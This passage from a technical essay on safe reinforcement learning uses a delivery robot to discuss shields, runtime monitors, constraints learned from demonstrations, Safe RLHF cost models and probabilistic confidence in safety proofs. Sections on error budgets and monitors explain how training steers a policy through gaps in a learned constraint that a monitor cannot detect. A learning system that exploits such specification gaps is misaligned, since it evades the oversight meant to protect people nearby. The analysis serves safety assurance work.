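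Engineers can do a lot about this assumption, unlike most of the others. They can fix the hardware, the software and the order of operations, and have the verifier follow exactly the same steps. They can also use networks that calculate with whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, for which rounding is much easier to bound. The proof then covers only that setup, so the team must verify the network again after changing the processor or even the number of images it handles at once. Rounding matters a great deal for a network from an untrusted supplier, but for one that the team trained itself, the assumptions about brakes and floors are probably a bigger worry.

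### Monitors and fallback controllers

When nobody can confirm an assumption in advance, the robot can at least check it while running. In 2018 Nathan Fulton and André Platzer described how to do this for a learning agent. Engineers first write down equations for how the machine moves, and prove that certain actions are safe in every situation the equations allow. The robot then runs two monitors:

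- One checks each action before it reaches the motors. If the proof does not cover the action, the robot takes one that it does cover. Researchers often call a component of this kind a shield.
- The other compares the robot's actual movement with the equations, and raises an alarm if they disagree.

As long as neither monitor finds a problem, the proof applies to the robot regardless of what it has learned. This is a big advantage over the convergence theorems for constrained Markov decision processes, which cover only particular learning algorithms. With a correct shield, a robot with a poorly trained network may be slow or useless, but it still takes only safe actions.

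An alarm from the second monitor means the proof no longer applies. Many systems then switch to a fallback controller, a simple program that, for example, stops the machine. Fulton and Platzer instead let the agent try actions that were not proved safe, since the proved actions may no longer be safe either. They reward the agent for returning to conditions that match the equations.

But the alarm may come too late. Suppose the team has tuned the robot on dry concrete, where it brakes at 1 m/s², and has set its speed at 1.5 m/s. The robot needs 1.125 metres to stop and has 2 metres available. Then rain halves the braking to 0.5 m/s², and the robot needs 2.25 metres. The monitor cannot measure the weaker braking until the robot brakes, and by then even an instant alarm could not keep the robot out of the bay, because the fallback controller would apply the same brakes. The robot would end up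 25 centimetres inside.

A monitor also depends on its sensors. If the wheels lock and the robot slides, a sensor that counts wheel turns indicates that the robot has stopped. A monitor that checks the robot's position against the learned zone cannot detect that the zone leaves out part of the bay. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has a similar weakness, because it becomes more cautious only after a violation.

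The operator can gain time by checking the assumption earlier, for instance by having the robot test its brakes in an empty part of the yard at the start of each trip. In 2019 Fulton and Platzer proposed keeping several models and allowing only actions that are safe in all of them, until measurements rule some out. A robot that allows for both dry and wet concrete would approach the bay at no more than about 1.22 m/s, the highest speed that leaves half a metre in the wet. It could go faster once a brake test ruled out the wet model. The method works only if one of the models is right. On ice, with braking of 0.2 m/s², the robot would need about 3.7 metres to stop from 1.22 m/s.

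## Constraints learned from demonstrations and feedback

The delivery robot's team can only prove or monitor properties of the learned cost ĉ, which a program inferred from routes people drove by remote control. Whether these proofs and monitoring protect anyone depends on how the program inferred the forbidden zone and where ĉ differs from the true cost c.

### From safe routes to a forbidden zone

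The usual method, inverse constraint learning, starts from safe demonstrations and a known reward, such as a bonus for quick delivery. If a skilled driver gives up reward, the method assumes that a constraint was the reason. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an expert who takes the longer of two routes because a lion is on the shorter one's bridge. An agent that sees only the expert's route can infer that it should avoid that bridge, without knowing about the lion.

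Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the method as a game between a policy and a constraint. For the robot, it would go like this:

1. The program trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. At first nothing is off limits, so the robot cuts straight through the loading bay.
2. A classifier compares the places this policy visits with the places the drivers visited. It gives a high cost to those that only the policy visits.
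3. The program trains a new policy under the new constraint. This one might cut across a corner of the bay that the classifier did not mark.
4. The classifier updates the constraint, using all the policies so far, and the cycle repeats.

The program must be given the drivers' real reward. If the drivers avoid a gravel path because it rattles the parcels, and the reward given to the program omits rattling, the program will label gravel as dangerous.

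A learned constraint can also forbid far too much. Training methods often give the policy a bonus for acting randomly, so it wanders everywhere, and the classifier then marks every place the demonstrators did not visit as forbidden. Kim and colleagues address this by combining demonstrations of many tasks that share one constraint. They tested this on a simulated robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. A constraint learned from one task included walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and merging them also failed, but one constraint learned from all ten tasks together roughly matched the real walls.

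### Guarantees about the true cost

Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task, at least one round of the game produces a constraint under which a trained policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. The policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. This is a stronger result than convergence with respect to ĉ, because it limits c itself.

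The proof requires the true constraint to be among the candidates, but the program need not find it. If the policies kept violating the true constraint more than the expert did, the classifier would have done better by choosing that constraint, but the selection procedure always does nearly as well as the best fixed choice. The proof also assumes that the program solves each training problem exactly and has enough demonstrations to determine the expert's average behaviour.

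For new tasks, Kim and colleagues assume that someone draws both the demonstrated tasks and the new ones at random from the same source. The excess true cost is then small on average over tasks, with high probability, so a particular new delivery route can still be dangerous. The number of demonstrated tasks grows as

log(|F|/δ) × (2T)²/ε²

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, T is the length of a task and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The term in the bound that depends on ε is 3εT. For trips of 500 steps, keeping this term to one step in the bay requires ε = 1/1,500, and the formula gives more than two trillion tasks even without the logarithm. The maze needed ten.

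The method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does not require knowing the reward. It describes each demonstrated policy by a few averages, called features, and assumes that every true cost is a weighted sum of these. Suppose one driver averages 4 steps per trip in the north aisle and none in the south, while another averages none in the north and 6 in the south. If both are safe, a robot that averages 2 and 3 is also safe, whatever the weights and limits are, because each of its costs is halfway between theirs. The algorithm therefore allows any policy whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones.

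Lindner and colleagues also prove that this is the largest set anyone can guarantee, because for any policy outside it, some constraint fits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. The guarantee weakens when the program has to estimate the averages from recorded trips. With ten features, 20 demonstrated policies, a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, their formula requires about 300,000 trips per policy.

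Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to such mixtures can only replay what the experts did. That is true if the features record every state and action separately, but coarser features allow more freedom. In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, a car trained only on demonstrations of left and right turns drove straight across an intersection without breaking the constraints. It needed about 200 demonstrations to get high rewards, and it stood still when the program could not find an allowed policy. Coarser features may also leave out whatever makes a policy dangerous.

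Lindner and colleagues prove that inferring a reward that explains the demonstrations, with no separate constraint, can be unsafe. In the example of the robot with two routes, the best policy under a budget of 1 takes the shortcut on one trip in five. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal must make both routes equally good, so always taking the shortcut is also optimal under that reward, even though it uses five times the budget.

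### Why demonstrations rarely identify one constraint

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) counted how many constraints fit a small set of data. They used a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region, where the task was to take the shortest safe route from a start to a goal. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible constraints. Each demonstrated route is safe, so it rules out every constraint that forbids any of its cells. It is also the shortest safe route, so every shorter route between the same two points must contain at least one unsafe cell. This rules out many more constraints.

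| Constraints still possible after | 1 route | 2 routes | 3 routes | 4 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the safe routes only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the shorter routes nobody took | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further demonstrations could narrow the last three possibilities to one. They differ in two cells, and every informative shorter route passes through both, so the data show that at least one of those cells is unsafe but not which.

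Chou and colleagues also found that a driver who travels in a straight line along the edge of a forbidden region reveals nothing about it, since the straight line was the shortest route anyway. Demonstrations can prove only the outer layer of the region unsafe, to a depth of one step. If the robot moves at most 1.5 metres per step, it will already have broken the rule before it reaches the middle of the bay, so demonstrations give no separate evidence about the middle. This gap is harmless as long as the robot has to cross the outer layer to get there.

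Kim and colleagues give a condition under which demonstrations identify the constraint exactly, but it requires as many different optimal policies as there are combinations of state and action. For a robot with 10,000 states and 10 actions, that is 100,000 policies, each of which must earn less reward than it could without the constraint. They consider exact identification the wrong goal, because the constraint only needs to be right in places where the robot might go in pursuit of reward.

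The program therefore needs a rule for places that the evidence doesn't show to be either safe or unsafe, and the methods use different rules. Anwar and colleagues prefer the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations, which treats doubtful places as safe. Lindner and colleagues treat doubtful behaviour as unsafe. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, sort places into guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe and uncertain.

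Guarantees about a forbidden region learned from demonstrations depend on the shape the method assumes for that region. If it assumes a single rectangle, a few demonstrated routes can show whether many places are forbidden, but the guarantees may be false if there are two rectangles. The demonstrations can't show how many rectangles there are, because part of the region may not have affected any of them. Assuming a generous upper limit on the number keeps the guarantees valid but leaves it uncertain whether more places are forbidden.

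Better data can narrow the choice. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) has the program choose the start and goal points of new demonstrations to cover the areas where it is most uncertain. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn a model of how the machine moves and use it to generate behaviour that is close to the demonstrations but would have earned more reward. The program treats this behaviour as evidence of what is unsafe, so nobody has to perform it. The method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, but it depends on the learned model. They note that inverse constrained reinforcement learning has few guarantees about how accurately it recovers a constraint.

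### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

Even with perfect data, the learned set may not be the one people expect. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as those where the robot is in the bay. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding that harm. For example, a robot that can brake but not swerve needs 1.125 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second on dry concrete. If it is heading straight for the bay at that speed from one metre away, it is already in the tube.

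Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, first prove a lemma. An expert who maximises some objective while never entering the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who never enters the tube. The proof has two halves:

- A policy that enters the tube will end up in the failure set. So a policy that always avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube.
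- The tube contains the failure set. So a policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set.

Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which of the two sets the expert had in mind.

The theorem then identifies which set the program recovers in an ideal case. The program begins with no constraint and trains a policy that has a bonus for randomness, so that it visits every state. The expert has the same bonus and visits every state outside the tube. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

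ĉ(s) = log(ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s))

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. Inside the tube the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite. Everywhere else both frequencies are positive and the score is finite. The states with an infinite score are exactly the tube, after a single round.

Real drivers do not visit every safe state, and the ideal classifier would also give an infinite score to any safe state they never visited. Qadri and colleagues point out that with many tasks, the drivers only have to cover the safe states collectively. The first half of the lemma's proof also needs care when there are disturbances such as wind, because the paper defines the tube by the worst possible disturbance, and an expert in milder conditions might pass through it unharmed.

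To test the result without a perfect classifier, Qadri and colleagues simulated a Dubins car, a simple vehicle described by its position and heading. The car had to drive between various points without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1, while a disturbance pushed it. An agile version could adjust its speed and rate of turn by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. For each version, they collected about 200 expert demonstrations with different starts and goals and ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on them. They also calculated each version's true tube numerically on a grid of 8 million points.

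The less agile car had a visibly larger tube, and the constraint learned from its demonstrations was larger too. Both learned constraints resembled the calculated tubes, with errors that Qadri and colleagues attribute to places the experts rarely visited. For the agile car, the tube nearly matched the obstacle itself. They say that earlier research mostly used agile systems, which gave the impression that the method recovers the failure set. This may explain why Anwar and colleagues could report that learned constraints transfer to agents with different bodies. The new evidence comes from one simple vehicle and one obstacle, but the lemma gives good reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

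### Moving a constraint to another machine

The tube depends on the robot, so a constraint learned on one robot may not suit another. Qadri and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which the program has recovered the tube exactly and the second robot's policy never enters it.

A constraint learned from a less agile machine makes a more agile one overcautious. Suppose the drivers demonstrated with a fully laden robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² and needs 2.25 metres to stop. The learned constraint would also make an unladen robot that brakes at 1 m/s² start slowing down 2.25 metres from the bay, although it needs only half that distance.

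A constraint learned from a very agile machine, one that can stop or turn almost instantly, is roughly the failure set, and it works well on a less agile machine. If the team trains the laden robot with its own brakes and never lets it enter the bay, the robot has to learn to brake 2.25 metres away to stay out. By the lemma, it does no worse than a robot trained on its own tube. A constraint learned from a moderately agile machine can make a less agile one overcautious, because the constraint already includes some stopping room and the second machine has to add its own.

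In this analysis, a transferred constraint can reduce reward but does not cause accidents. Accidents could happen if a team instead treated the learned set as a complete list of unrecoverable states and installed a shield that lets the robot do anything until it reaches the edge of the set. The shield relies on every state outside the set being recoverable, which is true only for the machine that gave the demonstrations or a more agile one. For example, at 1.5 metres per second, the edge of a set learned from the unladen robot is 1.125 metres from the bay. A laden robot that starts braking there stops 1.125 metres inside the bay.

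*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses learned constraints to build functions that controllers can use to keep a system in safe states. For this to work, the demonstrations have to come from a machine whose brakes and steering match those of the system being controlled.

Lindner and colleagues' constraint is less sensitive to such changes. It limits totals, such as time spent too close to another car, whatever actions produce them. In their simulation, a constraint learned among defensive drivers remained safe among aggressive ones. But the features still have to measure the harm directly. For example, a limit on time spent within two metres of the bay would need revising for a robot with worse brakes.

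### Costs learned from human labels

Language models are the main case where people supply judgements instead of demonstrations. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to label a model's answers as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and to say which of two answers was more harmful. They trained a cost model C on these labels, assuming that

P(answer a is judged more harmful than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(a) − C(b)))

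Dai and colleagues added a term to the training that pushes the cost C of harmful answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. They originally aimed to keep C at or below zero for every answer. Because this is hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a multiplier λ, as in other primal–dual methods. Human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful. But limiting the average lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 20 average −2.5.

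*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* later added a guarantee with HC-RLHF, a method that applies a Seldonian safety test to the average cost of a language model's answers. The theorem assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The cost comes from a learned model, so the proof would hold even if that model had learned to measure the length of answers instead of their harm.

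The zero point of that cost model is also doubtful, because HC-RLHF leaves out the extra term that Dai and colleagues used and trains only on comparisons. Adding 10 to every score would leave the differences, and so the training objective, unchanged, but it would move every answer scored between −10 and 0 across a threshold of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that Dai and colleagues' model has a related flaw, because it can give a positive cost to an answer that people labelled safe just because another safe answer was slightly better. The paper also argues that the model reacts too strongly to alarming keywords, and proposes training the cost model on absolute labels of harmful and harmless.

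In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit, as measured by the same learned cost. In a separate comparison that didn't use the cost model, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 new prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. This suggests that the learned cost at least partly reflects harmfulness, but the comparison doesn't measure how often the answers are harmful.

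Other recent results have the same scope. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proves that the last policy from training converges, which removes the need for a mixture of policies. For neural networks, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the best policy, and the constraints are again on learned scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged, generates several answers to each prompt and picks the one with the best balance of reward and learned cost. Its method for choosing λ sets the average learned cost at the limit, which gives the most helpful answers if the cost model is correct but leaves no margin for errors in that model.

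### An error budget

A simple inequality connects the learned constraint to the true one. Call a state missed if it is truly unsafe but the learned constraint marks it as safe. Every unsafe state is either marked or missed, so a trip that enters an unsafe state must enter a marked state or a missed one. Therefore

P(true violation) ≤ P(measured violation) + P(visiting a missed state)

All three are shares of the final policy's trips. The same argument applies to average costs, with the expected time in missed states as the last term.

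Suppose the robot enters the marked zone on 0.1% of its trips and passes through a missed strip of the bay on 2%. The true violation rate is then at most 2.1%, or up to about four violations a day at 200 trips a day, while the monitor would record only one every five days. A better convergence theorem can reduce only the 0.1%, so even with no measured violations, the upper bound would still be 2%.

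The second term also changes during training, because the policy looks for reward wherever the learned cost is zero. Suppose that before training the robot drifts across the missed strip on 2% of trips and otherwise takes the detour, and that the strip is quicker. Many training methods, including the one Li, Ju and Shroff analyse, add a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting policy. The best policy then has a known form:

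new probability of a route ∝ old probability × e^(S/β)

Here S is the route's reward minus λ times its learned cost. Both routes have a learned cost of zero, so λ has no effect on the choice between them, however high it goes. If the strip earns Δ more reward than the detour, training multiplies the odds of taking it by e^(Δ/β):

| Δ/β | Trips through the missed strip | Limit on true violations |
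|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 2% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% |

The measured violation rate is assumed to be 0.1% in every row, so a monitor that uses ĉ would show no change. A stricter budget on the learned cost could make things worse by closing the routes through the marked part of the bay and leaving the missed strip as the only shortcut. Keeping the policy close to its starting point limits the damage but also how much the policy can learn.

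A classifier's error rate on the original demonstrations is therefore the wrong number to put in the budget. The drivers had no reason to visit the missed strip, so it might appear in almost none of their data but in most of the robot's trips. The operator instead needs an observer to record the true cost on the trained robot's own trips, as in the earlier test of 300 trips. If the observer finds no violations in 3,000 trips that the learned constraint passed as clean, then by the same calculation the second term is probably below about 0.1%. That estimate holds only until further training changes the policy.

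Dai and colleagues partly dealt with the effect of training by repeating their procedure three times. In each round they collected labels on answers from the current model, and from the second round they also searched for prompts that made it misbehave. The new labels could then correct mistakes in the cost model that the previous round of training had exploited. However, the final model is always trained after the last labels are collected, so the labels don't cover its answers.

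## How far a proof should raise confidence

The delivery robot's operator has a theorem and some doubts about whether its premises hold. The operator must use both to judge how likely the robot is to enter the loading bay more often than it should. Probability theory gives a rule for combining them, but people have to supply most of the numbers.

### The premises formula

When a scientific report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the chance that it is not. For a theorem, the formula is

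P(failure) = P(failure | premises hold) × P(premises hold) + P(failure | premises fail) × P(premises fail)

The bar means "given that". Either all the premises hold or at least one fails, so the two terms cover every case without overlap. The premises include everything the conclusion depends on, such as a correct proof and a learned zone that covers the real bay.

Suppose the theorem allows a 0.001 chance that training produces an unsafe policy. The operator is 90% sure of the premises, and thinks an unsafe policy is 30% likely if they fail. The risk is then

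0.001 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0309

| Error allowed by the theorem | Premises hold | Unsafe policy if they fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 30% | 3.1% |
| 0.000001 | 90% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 30% | 0.4% |

Making the theorem's error a thousand times smaller barely changes the risk, because nearly all of the risk comes from the second term. Raising confidence in the premises to 99% removes most of the risk.

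Ord and colleagues considered the objection that doubt about an argument could equally mean the risk is lower than the report's estimate. They agreed that this can be true of ordinary estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. In their example, an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

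They also replied to the worry that nobody could ever show that anything is safe, because every argument might be flawed. A second, independent argument can cover cases where the first one fails. For example, physicists argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would quickly decay. They then argued that if black holes did not decay and could quickly consume the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

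### Where the numbers come from

The operator can build up the 10% doubt about the premises from smaller doubts:

| Premise | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The proof is correct | 1% |
| The code runs the theorem's algorithm | 2% |
| The learned zone covers the bay | 5% |
| The site behaves as the model assumes | 2% |

The chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum, 10%, even if the doubts are related. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this the sum of doubts. If a machine-checked proof removed the first doubt, the robot's risk would fall from 3.1% to 2.8%. If a survey of the bay cut the third doubt to 1%, the risk would fall to 1.9%.

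Using 30% for every broken premise is too simple, because some broken premises are more dangerous than others. Adam's convergence theorem was false, yet the algorithm still trained networks well. A gap in the learned zone is more dangerous, because training can steer the policy through it.

Ord and colleagues estimated how much doubt to allow by looking at how often people make mistakes in similar work. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Under a statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher. They also judged, from studies of hospital dosing errors, that one mistake per thousand simple calculations was a reasonable estimate.

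A safety argument for one particle collider put the risk of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in the argument. Their corrected estimate was still tiny, so a flawed argument does not always mean the system is dangerous.

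There is less evidence about formal proofs. Littlewood and Strigini complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They had already pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even someone who knew a proof was wrong would not know the system's failure rate, which could be very high or very low. SafeOpt is a rare case where researchers have measured what happens when a premise fails. Up to 29% of runs were then unsafe, depending on the function.

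A development team could also rely on its record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

It takes eight successes to reach 90% confidence and 98 to reach 99%. The projects must also be similar, but there is no accepted way to measure similarity between software projects.

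### Probability of perfection

A proof can support the claim that a system will never fail in a given way, however long it runs, which is different from the claim that it rarely fails. The degree of belief that it will never fail in that way is called the probability of perfection. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice, including proof, is evidence of perfection but does not directly support any particular failure rate above zero.

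*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed how to use this probability when a simple system backs up a complex one. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

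It would be a mistake to estimate how often two complex systems, or channels, fail together by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each channel fails only on a tenth of those. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying gives one joint failure in a million. But both channels fail on one in 100 difficult demands, so the true rate is one in 10,000. Experiments have found the same effect. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe a test of 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

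If the second channel may be perfect, multiplication does work:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the first channel fails and the second is imperfect.
3. Imperfection is a property of the second channel's design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Given the two probabilities, the first channel's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about it.
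4. The probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the first channel's failure rate and p_B is the probability that the second is imperfect.

This is an upper limit because the last step assumes that an imperfect second channel fails every time the first one does.

In practice, people have to estimate p_A and p_B, and one doubt can affect both estimates. If the first channel fails in testing, for example, an assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements for either channel. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate probability C, and assume that the system always fails if the shared fault exists:

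P(failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates, excluding shared faults. With C at one in 100,000, P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the limit is about two in 100,000. Reducing both P_A and P_B to one in 10,000 would make their product one in 100 million, but the limit would still be about one in 100,000 because C is unchanged.

### A learned policy with a verified monitor

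The robot's learned policy can serve as the complex channel, and a monitor that stops the robot before it enters the bay can serve as the simple one. Suppose tests show that the policy alone would enter on 1% of trips, and that a proof and a careful review leave a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect. The probability of entering on a given trip is then at most

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If the team retrains the policy, the proof of the monitor still applies, but the team has to measure the policy's failure rate again.

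There is a 99% chance that the monitor works and the robot never enters the bay, and a 1% chance that it may enter on up to one trip in 100. In the second case, 200 trips a day would mean up to two entries daily. The result therefore does not mean that the robot will enter once every 10,000 trips.

The calculation fails if the policy and the monitor both use the same learned zone. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the zone leaves out part of the bay. This is a shared fault, so C is 0.05 and the limit becomes

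0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.05

Even a perfect proof of the monitor would barely improve this, because the monitor's specification would have the same gap. Assuming that the robot then enters on every trip is pessimistic, but in the earlier example training raised the share of trips through a missed strip to as much as 75%.

Littlewood and Rushby describe two aircraft incidents with faults of this kind. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 correctly followed a faulty specification, which treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

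In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. A computer meant to move the fuel could not send its commands, but the system still classified it as healthy. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer used its readings only if both main fuel computers had failed. The mistaken definition of "healthy" therefore disabled the backup too.

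Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check conditions taken directly from the system's safety argument, such as how fuel is distributed between the tanks, rather than the monitored component's detailed requirements. For the robot, the monitor could use a surveyed map of the bay and its own position sensor. The map could still be wrong, but a gap in the learned zone would no longer disable both channels.

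### What testing can show

The calculation behind the earlier test of 300 clean trips also works for lower rates. If p, the robot's chance of entering the bay on a trip, is 0.001, the chance of n clean trips in a row, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the trials are independent and resemble normal use. The robot would need 15 days to complete them. The trials also test many of the theorem's premises at once, because an observer who sees the robot in the bay can record a failure without knowing whether the code, the zone or the brakes were at fault.

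The number of trials needed is about 3/p, so showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million trips, or 41 years. Aviation requirements are stricter. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a single copy would take over a million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

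Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. For someone with no prior knowledge of a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3,000 clean trips, the chance that the next 3,000 are also clean is only one half. This calculation is pessimistic because it gives no weight to the possibility that the system is perfect.

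A proof can justify some confidence that a monitor is perfect before it is tested. Suppose the proof makes the operator 90% sure of this, and an imperfect monitor would fail on one demand in 1,000. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the probability of imperfection falls from 10% to about 0.6%. But if an imperfect monitor would fail on only one demand in 100,000, the probability falls only to 9.7%. Because testing is better at exposing frequent failures than rare ones, the operator has to rely mainly on the proof to rule out rare failures.

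Tests also have premises. Littlewood and Rushby require test cases to occur as often as they would in real use, and each result to be judged correctly. If the observer notices only half of the robot's entries, 3,000 trips with no observed entry support a rate below one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made extensive simulated testing practical, so doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results had become more important.

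### Evidence that shares a fault

A proof and a test support each other less if they could both be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly indicating that the robot is safe. If the errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time, but if they have the same cause, both are wrong 10% of the time. If a test uses the learned zone to decide whether the robot entered the bay, an error in that zone could make both the test and the proof wrong. Using different tools doesn't guarantee independence either, since two Lean proof checkers accepted the same false proof.

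Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli give the example of program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century-long test would probably not reveal a joint failure.

### Criticism of quantified confidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. It found examples where nine of the methods gave implausible results, and little evidence that any of the twelve could be trusted. Most of the inventors had offered only a worked example as evidence. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, but used the same data to set up the method and to test it.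 Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, but their opinions do not show whether the method is accurate.

In one of the counterexamples, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another counterexample applies to methods that average the confidence in different claims. With one claim at 95% and another at 50%, the average is 72.5%. Dividing the first claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

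The premises formula does not have the first problem. If the operator has only 0.01% confidence in one premise, the calculated risk for the robot rises to 30%. But splitting the premises further can distort the result in the opposite direction. A cautious person who assigns 1% doubt to each premise gets a total doubt of 10% from ten premises and 50% from fifty. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences as a general method, partly because both make confidence in the final claim very low. They still use the premises formula to estimate the overall risk when an argument may be wrong.

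They reply to Graydon and Holloway that most of the counterexamples apply numbers to arguments that reviewers should already have rejected. In their approach, reviewers estimate their confidence only after accepting every step as true and dealing with every serious objection. This rules out extreme cases such as the 0.01% premise. It does not answer the more important criticism that nobody has shown the calculated figures to be accurate.

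Avoiding numbers has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also mention the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger, while engineers had serious concerns they had not quantified.

The operator can avoid false precision by trying a range of values. If the premises are between 80% and 99% likely to hold, and the chance of an unsafe policy when they fail is between 5% and 80%, the robot's risk ranges from 0.15% to 16%. That range is too wide to justify putting the robot into service, but it helps the operator decide what to work on. Almost all of the risk at the high end comes from the chance that the premises fail, while two-thirds of the risk at the low end comes from the error the theorem allows, so a better theorem would be useful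 there.

### When a proof adds much and when it adds little

If the premises stay the same, a proof reduces the risk by

P(premises hold) × (risk without the proof if the premises hold − error allowed by the proof)

Suppose the operator would put the chance of an unsafe policy at 20% without a proof, even if the premises held. With the other numbers as before, the overall risk would be 21% without the proof and 3.1% with it. Now suppose extensive testing has already reduced the 20% to 0.5%, and the 30% risk when the premises fail to 2%. The overall risk is then 0.65% without the proof and 0.29% with it, a reduction of less than half a percentage point.

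A theorem does not directly raise confidence when its premises are known to be false, as they usually are when convergence theorems are applied to the neural networks that teams train. A vacuous bound does not raise confidence either, even if every premise holds.

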